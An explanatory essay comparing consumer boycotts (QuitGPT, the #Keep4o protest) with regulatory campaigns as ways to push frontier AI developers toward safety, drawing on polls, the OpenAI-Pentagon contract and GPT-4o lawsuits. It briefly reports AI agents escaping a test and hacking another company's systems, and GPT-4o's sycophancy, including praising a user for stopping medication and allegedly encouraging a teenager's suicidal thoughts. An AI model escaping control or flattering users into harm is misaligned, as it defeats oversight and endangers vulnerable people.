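# Changing frontier AI companies: public campaigns for safety regulation compared with consumer and market pressure

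## The two routes and how each is supposed to work

People who want advanced AI to be safer can press the companies that build it in two ways. They can use the market, by cancelling subscriptions, switching to a rival or damaging a company's reputation, or they can campaign for new laws and the enforcement of existing ones. Between 2024 and late 2026, campaigners tried both on the same handful of firms, often at the same time.

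Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a few others. A model that can find flaws in software can also exploit them, and no developer can yet guarantee that a model will stay within the limits its operators set. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. According to the Straits Times article *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, neither company knew at first.

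Safety advocates want developers to test each model for dangerous abilities before release, and to hold it back if the results are bad. They want independent auditors to check those tests, and developers to report incidents like the one above promptly to someone with the power to act. Many also want slower development, which can mean anything from delaying one release to an international halt on training stronger models. Some of these demands are much harder for a developer to meet than others. An incident report takes some staff time, while a long pause could make a developer fall behind its rivals.

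Most of the large developers already publish a safety framework, a document that explains how the company assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do at given danger levels. Unless a law backs it, the framework is a voluntary public commitment that no authority can enforce as such. Much of the campaigning aims to turn these commitments into legal duties or to punish companies that break them.

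The campaigners differ in their aims and methods. PauseAI, an international volunteer movement, wants a halt to the training of the most powerful systems and holds street protests. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. ControlAI, which started in Britain, briefs legislators and asks them to back safety measures publicly. Encode, which grew out of a student movement, promotes state and federal bills in the United States. Public Citizen, an American consumer-advocacy organisation founded in 1971, added AI to its older causes, and other consumer groups took up AI through their work on privacy, fraud and child safety.

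Market pressure here means any attempt to change a company through its customers, investors, insurers or reputation, without using the state. Regulatory advocacy means public campaigning for new laws or standards, or for officials to use their existing powers. Petitioning a state attorney general to act on a broken promise is therefore regulatory advocacy, although it needs no new law. Either route has leverage if it can get a company to do something it would not otherwise have done, by making refusal worse for the company than yielding.

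### Leaving, complaining and going to the government

An unhappy customer can leave or stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit costs the company money at once, but the company learns little from it, since a cancelled subscription looks the same whether the customer objected to a safety lapse or found a cheaper chatbot. A complaint includes the reason, but managers can ignore it if they expect the customer to stay. Hirschman also saw that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the company then stops hearing their complaints. If all safety-minded users leave a developer, its remaining customers will on average care less about safety.

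*Private Politics* (2003), by the Stanford economist David Baron, distinguishes private politics, in which activists put pressure on a firm directly, from public politics, in which they go through legislatures, agencies and courts. These categories do not match Hirschman's. A boycott and a shareholder resolution are both private politics, but the boycott is exit and the resolution is voice. A letter to a senator is also voice, but it belongs to public politics. In practice the two kinds of politics overlap, because a company may yield to activists partly to avoid legislation.

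### The market chain

The market route starts with a grievance. A developer releases a model too early, breaks a promise or signs an unpopular contract, and enough people hear about it. Some of them then act by cancelling, switching to a rival, selling shares or damaging the company's reputation with future customers and recruits. The loss has to appear in figures that managers watch, and the managers have to connect it with the grievance. They then change course if they expect yielding to hurt the company less than carrying on.

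Consumer pressure most often fails at an early stage, when a grievance has to turn into lost customers. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though the wording of the question changed somewhat in between. Distrust of the technology stayed high over the same period. The half of adults who don't use chatbots have no subscription to cancel. Those who do can switch, but the common alternatives to ChatGPT (used by 44% of adults) are Google's Gemini (24%), Microsoft's Copilot (17%) and Meta AI (14%), so switching tends to move business from one large AI company to another. That could still reward the more careful company if customers could tell which one it was, but most people have no way to judge how well a developer tests for dangerous abilities.

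Consumer pressure also faces a collective-action problem. A person who cancels a subscription immediately loses a useful tool, but the company will not notice one missing subscriber, so cancelling makes sense only if many others do it too.

### The regulatory chain

In the regulatory route, public concern must first lead to political attention, such as hearings, questions to candidates, or a legislator willing to sponsor a bill. That attention must then lead to a legal duty that specifies who must do what. Finally, an agency or prosecutor must enforce the duty, which requires staff, knowledge of what happens inside the company, and penalties large enough to matter to it. The duty may be modest. A transparency law, for example, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents but doesn't set the safety level they must reach.

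Public campaigns for safety regulation most often fail after they have won attention but before a law imposes any duty on companies. A bill has to survive committees, floor votes and an executive's signature, and its opponents can block it at any one of those stages or settle for weakening it. The companies it would regulate have the resources to follow it through every stage, while most of the public does not.

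In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined how much public opinion affects policy by comparing nearly 1,800 proposed policy changes in the United States with opinion surveys. Once they allowed for what affluent people and organised interests wanted, the average citizen's wishes made almost no difference to what government did. Critics replied that average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so the average citizen still gets her way fairly often. That reply is less reassuring for AI rules, where the organised interests include some of the richest companies in the world.

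One example of the break came in the autumn of 2026, when political attention ended in another voluntary commitment. After weeks of public warnings from inside the industry, President Trump and technology executives agreed on voluntary safety measures, with no new binding federal rules, the Egyptian outlet El Balad reported in *86% of Americans support imposing independent safety standards on AI companies*.

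Enforcement can fail as well, though few laws on frontier AI have been in force long enough for anyone to judge.

### What people tell pollsters

Both routes start with public opinion, and most Americans favour regulation. Gallup surveyed US adults in spring 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think-tank on technology and national security. Campaigners often quote its finding that 80% said the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) gives the party split as 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents. This question is better than most because it mentions a possible drawback of the rules. In the same survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to some kind of rules, but that result is much less informative because hardly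 anyone opposes every possible rule. Gallup repeated the study in June 2026 with 3,152 adults, and its *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that use of AI had grown considerably while trust in it stayed low.

More recent polls cover whether people think the government does enough. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports on a University of Southern California poll of 2,980 adults in October 2026. Seventy-six per cent thought the government was doing "too little" to regulate AI, including 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) had found that 65% of 1,330 adult citizens gave the same answer, including 53% of Republicans. The two polls used different panels, so the eleven-point gap between them is not a reliable measure of change. Navigator Research's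 *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a safer comparison with its own earlier poll. In October 2026, 66% wanted more regulation, six points more than in December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Support therefore probably grew, but by less than eleven points.

For its August report, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Pew asked 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Seventy-one per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next twenty years. These answers don't show whether people support safety regulation, since someone can fear for her job without having any view on whether outsiders should audit OpenAI.

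In Pew's February survey, 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. These answers complicate the case for both routes. Many Americans evidently want more rules from a government they do not expect to write or apply them well. Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts outside government and industry, which fits the demand for outside audits.

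Slower development is popular too, but how popular depends on the options a pollster offers. In late September, an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew's figure in February, before the summer's incidents, was 63%. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Quinnipiac University's poll after the White House agreement offered a slowdown as well as a pause, and 30% chose a pause, 47% a slowdown, 14% the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to El Balad.

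The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found the same order of preferences among 1,007 likely voters in June. They preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Both that institute and the Future of Life Institute campaign for regulation, so the wording of their questions may be biased, though the university polls agree with theirs on standards. A pause seems to be many people's second choice. One reason may be competition with China. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in September, most respondents thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop it altogether.

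### Favouring a rule, voting for it and paying for it

People can tell a pollster they favour a rule without giving anything up, but a voter has only one vote for each office and must weigh many issues in casting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 76 voters in a hundred want more AI regulation but only three would switch candidates over it. A legislator who opposes regulation risks losing those three votes, and may decide that an industry donor's advertising is worth more. Navigator's respondents increasingly wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority, yet still ranked it below inflation and the economy. Voting on AI is also hard when the parties look alike on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Exit polls and campaign spending in the November 2026 midterm elections are better evidence about the political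 route than any approval figure.

In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, while 50% called it good for them personally. Someone who gives both answers has no strong reason to cancel a subscription, since she would lose her own benefit and society would hardly gain. She can still sensibly want a law, because it would bind every developer whether or not she cancels. In the Southern California poll, 73% of people who use AI every day thought the government was regulating it too little. Losing these customers would hurt AI companies most, but many of them seem to prefer regulation to leaving.

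### Five questions for each case

Campaigners are quick to claim victories, and companies like to present forced changes as their own idea. Five questions help to work out what happened in a given case.

1. **What did the campaigners demand?** A precise demand, such as publishing a safety report before a model's release, allows a comparison with the result. "Take safety seriously" does not.
2. **What did the company change, and did the change last?** A change in the direction of the demand is a concession, whether or not the campaign caused it. An announcement counts for less than a changed practice.
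3. **What else could explain it?** A lawsuit, a security incident, a revolt by employees, a rival's product or a plan that managers had already made can all produce a change in the same week as a protest. Timing alone is weak evidence.
4. **Does it bind?** A company can drop a voluntary commitment when circumstances change. A statute, a court order or a signed settlement with a state is harder to escape, if somebody enforces it.
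5. **Does it concern the danger of frontier models?** Many campaigns against AI companies are about privacy, military contracts, or the water and power that data centres use. These may be good causes, but a company that gives way on the site of a data centre has not shown that the same pressure would make it delay a dangerous model.

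## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, began in early February 2026 over political donations. The previous autumn, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The couple also gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC financed by the AI industry. Brockman's largest previous federal donation was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. OpenAI responded that its employees' political giving is personal and that the company itself has not donated to any super PAC, Everything-PR (2026) reported.

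The organisers also objected that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, was screening job applicants with a tool that ran on an OpenAI model. On its website, QuitGPT said it expected to win because OpenAI was losing three times as much as it earned, ChatGPT was losing market share, and its users were mostly young and progressive. It argued that a wave of cancellations could therefore tip the company into crisis and warn other chief executives against siding with Trump. A few of the site's complaints were closer to safety. Futurism quoted passages about chatbots that flatter users into dependence and employees who had left OpenAI over its leaders' "recklessness".

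The campaign spread quickly on Instagram, where one post drew about 36 million views, and the actor Mark Ruffalo backed it. In mid-February the organisers reported just over 17,000 sign-ups but claimed 700,000 "commitments" on their website, according to Particle.news' *QuitGPT Pushes ChatGPT Cancellations Over Brockman Donation to Trump PAC*, and there was no independent proof of mass cancellations.

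### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's deal

At the end of February, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival and the maker of the chatbot Claude, gave boycotters a much bigger grievance. Anthropic had won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. The Pentagon now wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's limits, but the company refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values and that some were beyond what today's technology can do safely and reliably, as Farrant reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*.

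On Friday 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government normally keeps for firms with ties to foreign adversaries (Fortune, 2026). Hours later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that his company would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. OpenAI had already held a one-year military contract worth up to $200 million since June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

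Altman said the Pentagon had accepted the same two limits from OpenAI that Anthropic had fought for. Many people doubted him, since the government had just punished Anthropic for insisting on them. QuitGPT told its supporters that OpenAI had agreed to "killer robots and mass surveillance", which overstated what the contract allowed. A Reddit post urging people to cancel and delete ChatGPT collected 30,000 upvotes, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*.

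### What the app figures measure

Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates how people use mobile apps, estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday to Saturday 28 February (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). The average day-to-day change over the previous month had been 9%.

A rise of 295% means that nearly four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday, but it doesn't show what share of users left. If one user in a thousand had deleted ChatGPT on Friday (an invented figure), about four in a thousand would have deleted it on Saturday. The surge lasted longer than a day, since daily uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March averaged three times their level over the month before.

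Subscribers who delete the ChatGPT app are still charged unless they also cancel their subscription, and anyone who deletes the app can still use ChatGPT in a web browser. When a free user leaves for good, OpenAI loses no subscription revenue.

Lee's other figures point the same way, but some are much stronger evidence than others. ChatGPT's US downloads grew 14% on Friday, then fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. One-star reviews rose 775% on Saturday, and the app received more than 5,000 of them on Monday, though leaving a bad review takes little effort. The number of Americans using the app fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday. But Lee put the fall from the previous week at only 2%, which suggests that much of the drop was an ordinary weekend lull. Visits to the website fell more, by 17% from the previous week.

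Claude became more popular as ChatGPT seemed to be losing popularity. It reached first place in Apple's US App Store on Saturday, and on Monday 2 March it passed ChatGPT in total US downloads for the first time. But Claude had already risen from 124th on 28 January to within a few dozen places of the top by 22 February, so most of the climb came before the break with the Pentagon.

A chart position is also a poor guide to the size of a company's loss, because it depends on new downloads over a short period. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about sixty times as large as Claude's. If one ChatGPT user in a hundred had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60% and ChatGPT's would have shrunk by 1%. A boycott can therefore greatly increase a small rival's audience without much reducing its target's.

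### What the campaign counted

QuitGPT published much larger numbers than Sensor Tower's data could support. It claimed 2.5 million participants in early March, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, and four million by June, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. Each total combined several kinds of action.

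| When | Total claimed | What the campaign counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 700,000 | Sharing on social media or joining on the website | Particle.news; definition from QuitGPT |
| Start of March | 1.5 million | Cancelling, sharing boycott messages or signing up | Farrant |
| About a week after the deal | 2.5 million | Cancelling, pledging to stop or sharing news of the boycott | FOX 4 |
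| June | 4 million | Website signatures, social media shares and app usage data | Tom's Guide |

None of these is a count of cancelled subscriptions. Someone who has never used ChatGPT can share a post, and a subscriber who shares three posts, signs up for the boycott and then keeps paying may appear in the total several times.

In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a non-profit that helps technology workers disclose information safely, the organisers gave a separate estimate that the campaign had directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org noted that it had not verified this figure. The organisers also said that uninstalls had risen by almost 600% after the Pentagon deal, about double Sensor Tower's figure for the Saturday, so their other estimates also deserve some caution.

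OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users at the time. Even if the 2.5 million had all been different people who stopped using ChatGPT, they would have made up less than 0.3% of those users. Paying subscribers are a much smaller group, and 200,000 of them would matter more to the company than the same number of free users.

### What changed in the contract

OpenAI published part of the contract on 28 February and the additional clauses on 2 March, both in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The original terms let the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes". They ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and required any handling of that information to comply with existing law.

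Critics worried about personal information that is legally for sale. Data brokers sell records of where phones have been, which websites people visit and how they spend money. An agency that would need a warrant to track someone's phone may be able to buy the same coordinates instead, and the Defense Intelligence Agency has done so, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). Capable AI models make this more worrying because they could assemble millions of scattered records into a file on each person, which would take human analysts far too long. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explained that the first version of the contract named only "private information", which might not have covered purchased data.

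The new clauses state that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired" personal information. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a further agreement. That assurance is not in the clauses OpenAI published.

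The amendment did not change the terms on weapons. Those terms bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so they forbid only what those rules already forbid. OpenAI argued that its real protection was technical, because the models would run in the cloud rather than on a drone or missile, OpenAI would operate its own safety filters, and its staff would stay involved. It also said that the contract fixed the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood in February, so later changes in the law would not loosen them.

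Lawyers and former officials were unconvinced, mainly because of the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". US agencies have long gathered Americans' data while spying on foreigners, which they call incidental collection. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the wording would let the department do much as it liked and then apologise. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a super PAC partly funded by Anthropic, did not believe the contract contained the restriction on the NSA. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said OpenAI could settle the matter only by releasing the contract, but the company's head of national security told a critic that she did not feel obliged to share it.

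The amendment was still a concession, and a substantial one on purchased data, but it is harder to judge how binding it is. OpenAI and the Pentagon had not formally signed the new language when Axios reported it. OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it, but the customers who objected cannot enforce the terms or even read them in full.

### Why OpenAI amended it

Altman announced the change three days after announcing the deal. He had gone back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, to rework the terms, and admitted that rushing the deal out on the Friday had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The backlash probably caused the amendment, given how quickly it came, but several groups were putting pressure on OpenAI that weekend.

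OpenAI also faced pressure from its own employees. Townhall reported that almost 500 people at OpenAI and Google signed a letter during the dispute. Some OpenAI staff questioned the deal in public. Altman wrote his explanation as an internal message to employees before he posted it on X. AI companies have good reason to listen to their researchers, who are scarce and can easily find work at a rival.

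Legal criticism probably determined what the amendment covered. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said it had become clear over the weekend that the original wording left "legitimate questions unanswered", particularly about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. The new clauses address that problem directly, but they do much less about autonomous weapons and donations, which angered QuitGPT's supporters at least as much.

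Cancellations could make the problem with the contract urgent for OpenAI but, as Hirschman's account of exit would predict, could not show the company which sentence to rewrite. The Decoder said that employees' public doubts and the loss of users to Claude together got OpenAI's attention, and QuitGPT's organisers themselves credit both public and employee pressure.

The Pentagon also had reasons to agree. It had just broken with one AI supplier and needed another, and it insisted that it had never wanted to spy on Americans, so it gave up little by accepting a clause against doing so. Anthropic had also asked for limits on surveillance, but as a condition of doing business and during a public fight. The boycott probably hastened the amendment, but there is no evidence that OpenAI would have left the contract unchanged if only its employees and the lawyers had complained.

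### What lasted

The donations that started the boycott are the clearest test of its lasting effect, because they were unrelated to the Pentagon. QuitGPT wanted OpenAI's executives to commit to ending all donations to Trump and to the technology industry's super PACs. Its organisers said they would call off the boycott only after OpenAI had met this demand and had verifiably refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, and they were still boycotting in June.

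The Brockmans had meanwhile pledged a further $25 million to Leading the Future for 2026, according to a Wired report that Ftrain quotes. In its filing, Leading the Future (2026) declared receipts of $25.2 million for January to March, but that total doesn't show whether the Brockmans had paid what they pledged. The super PAC had $51.1 million in hand at the end of March.

ChatGPT also kept growing. Sensor Tower estimated that its app reached one billion monthly users in May, 62% more than a year earlier, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*. Claude's users grew by 640% over the same year and Meta AI's by 973%, both from much smaller bases. Meta AI had no part in the Pentagon dispute, so a rival's rapid growth is not in itself evidence that the boycott worked.

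eWeek's *ChatGPT Hits 1 Billion App Users As AI Trust Concerns Persist* points out that the one billion figure is worldwide and covers only the app. The number of American users could still have fallen, and the figure does not show how many people pay. But it does rule out the collapse that QuitGPT hoped to bring about.

Most of the fall in ChatGPT's market share that supporters of the boycott often cite happened before the campaign existed. Financial News (2026) reported an estimate by the research firm Apptopia that ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market dropped from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026. Over the same period, Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Elon Musk's Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%, according to Fortune (2026). Grok is the one chatbot QuitGPT strongly advises against, so its gains had little to do with users' ethical concerns. Any further loss of share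 after February can be attributed to the boycott only after accounting for this earlier trend.

### The case for a boycott, and for which demand

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman made the fullest argument for QuitGPT in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, a reprint of his Guardian article of early March. He argues that successful boycotts are narrow and easy. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, targeted only the city's buses, which they stayed off for 381 days beginning in 1955. Bud Light's customers in 2023 only had to order a different beer. Campaigns against Facebook and Amazon failed because leaving meant giving up friends, photographs or a service people relied on. ChatGPT is a better target, he argues, because cancelling takes ten seconds, other chatbots are about as good, and OpenAI is losing so much money that its investors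 watch subscriber numbers closely.

Bregman is right that QuitGPT asked little of people, which helps to explain how fast it grew. The organisers say that Scott Galloway, a business professor, narrowed his broader campaign against technology companies to ChatGPT. But leaving takes ten seconds, and customers can return just as quickly whenever OpenAI releases a better model. The Montgomery bus boycott is also a less encouraging precedent than it looks, because Black passengers were most of the bus company's riders and a lawsuit contributed to the outcome. The boycott ended after the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against segregated buses.

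While QuitGPT was still small, the sociologist Dana Fisher argued that cancelled subscriptions rarely change what a company does unless they reach a critical mass, as the Montgomery bus boycott did. The best available figures for ChatGPT suggest a sharp burst of departures from a vast user base, which is enough to embarrass a company briefly but probably not to threaten it. OpenAI's response fits this reading, since the company quickly agreed to an amendment that required little sacrifice, and the Brockmans' donations apparently continued.

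Meeting all of QuitGPT's formal demands would also have done little to reduce the dangers of frontier models. The demands included none of the safety advocates' main aims, such as independent audits or slower development. The closest was a ban on autonomous weapons, which critics oppose partly because they consider current models too unreliable to be trusted with lethal force. Ending the donations might have indirectly helped advocates of regulation, since Leading the Future opposes politicians it considers hostile to AI. But QuitGPT recommended Claude and Gemini as replacements, so customers who followed its advice were still using a frontier developer's product.

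In September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, called for a boycott over frontier safety. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) responded to a public admission by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said his company did not yet have a plan for controlling systems much more capable than people. Marcus thinks extinction is unlikely but fears catastrophes short of it, such as AI-designed pathogens or attacks on critical infrastructure. He wants companies to stop building AI they cannot make trustworthy, or at least to stop deploying it. The boycott would end once they had fixed this.

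Marcus's boycott targets generative AI as a whole, so his supporters could not switch to a rival. This avoids a weakness in QuitGPT's approach, but it gives up both qualities Bregman thinks a boycott needs, because the target is an entire industry and taking part means giving up chatbots altogether. Marcus's demand for a pause is also much more expensive to meet than a contract amendment. He calls a boycott a last resort because he no longer expects the government to act. He came away hopeful after testifying to the US Senate in 2023, but he says nothing substantial has reached a vote since.

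## When customers want the less safe product: GPT-4o and the suit against slowing down

The people who cancelled ChatGPT in early 2026 wanted OpenAI to behave more responsibly. Six months earlier, other customers had threatened to cancel because OpenAI had taken away GPT-4o, a warm and often flattering model that many of them had grown attached to. Families soon began suing OpenAI over GPT-4o, which they blamed for the deaths of their relatives. This makes it possible to compare what customers and courts each got OpenAI to do about the same model.

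OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's standard model. The launch brought the app's largest jump in revenue up to that point, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Appfigures cited in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and people tend to rate an answer highly when it agrees with them, so this can teach a model to agree even when the user is wrong. OpenAI had given too much weight to immediate "thumbs up" ratings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

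The result was sometimes funny, as when the model praised absurd business ideas, but it also congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could endanger people's mental health. The company also said that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had sided with the users in a trial, who liked the model.

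Other users then mocked the new personality on social media. Altman admitted on 27 April that it had become annoying, and OpenAI began restoring the earlier version the next day. Market pressure worked about as well here as it ever does on a safety problem, because users noticed the fault within hours and OpenAI could go back to a version it already had. The complaints very probably caused the reversal, although customers' approval had helped cause the problem. Someone who gives a thumbs up to a pleasant answer is judging only that answer, and can't see what months of such answers might do to a person in a crisis.

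### The model customers wanted back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. The company said GPT-5 was less sycophantic, with the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to draw out flattery falling from 14.5% to under 6%. Many users called the new model cold and protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. The next day, Altman promised to let paying subscribers choose GPT-4o again, and within a week all of them could. He also promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

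*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protest on X. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work. Some posts did both, so roughly two-thirds did neither. Many paying customers objected mainly to losing a choice they thought they had paid for, and some had spent months fitting their work around how the model behaved. The protesters wanted to keep a familiar product and could not easily see its risks to other users, so it would be unfair to say they wanted a dangerous one.

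The protest got quick results for much the same reasons as the complaints in April. OpenAI still had the model, the demand was precise, and the protesters were paying customers who could leave. The protest may also have influenced later models. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) studied Reddit posts about chatbots and found a backlash around GPT-5, followed by a recovery around GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released that November and advertised as warmer.

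Users' attachment could make a harmful model hard to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) argues that as users become attached, companies and regulators have less time to change a model's behaviour effectively. It recommends replacing models gradually, with clear notice and a period when both the old and new models are available.

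### Lawsuits over the same model

On 26 August 2025, about two weeks after GPT-4o's return, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Raines alleged that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to launch the model ahead of a Google product. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

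A family's lawsuit is a private claim, but it relies on the state, because a court can order a company to pay damages and hand over internal documents. OpenAI had reason to think such a claim could succeed. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

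| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The Raine family | Sued OpenAI |
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI | Said it would soon introduce parental controls |
| 11 September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission | Ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots |
| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI | Said it would estimate users' ages and apply stricter rules to likely minors, hours before parents testified in the Senate |
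| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI | Launched parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor | Signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI | Said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI | Deadline for ending those chats |
| 1 January 2026 | California | SB 243 took effect |

OpenAI had already begun work on how ChatGPT responds to distressed users, but the suit almost certainly led it to release parental controls sooner. The controls let a parent link to a teenager's account, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The teenager has to agree to the link and can undo it, but the parent is notified if they do. The controls were a real concession, but OpenAI kept selling the product to the same people.

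The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law in the United States, used an existing power to demand information from seven companies for a study. It did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. The companies included OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI, so the inquiry reached most of the frontier developers at once.

State senator Steve Padilla had introduced SB 243 in January 2025, so the Raines' suit can't have prompted the bill, though it gave legislators a reason to finish it. The law requires companies to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to software and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and, on the same day, vetoed a stricter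 bill, AB 1064, that would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the company could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms.

Character.AI gave up the most when it stopped selling its main product to a whole group of customers, though by its own account they were less than a tenth of its users. SB 243 did not require this. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, and it was also fighting several families in court, with whom it and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. No customer campaign of this period got a chatbot company to turn away a class of willing users. But Character.AI is much smaller than the frontier developers and was probably easier to pressure.

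Seven more lawsuits in November 2025 accused OpenAI of causing psychological harm. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, thought they might lead to a mass tort, in which courts handle many people's injury claims together. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February despite another protest.

OpenAI explained the removal of GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's following, because only paying customers could choose it, and 0.1% of hundreds of millions of users is still hundreds of thousands of people. The suits gave OpenAI another obvious reason to remove the model, but there is no direct evidence of how much they influenced the decision. The customers' victory lasted six months, while the duties in SB 243 remained in force.

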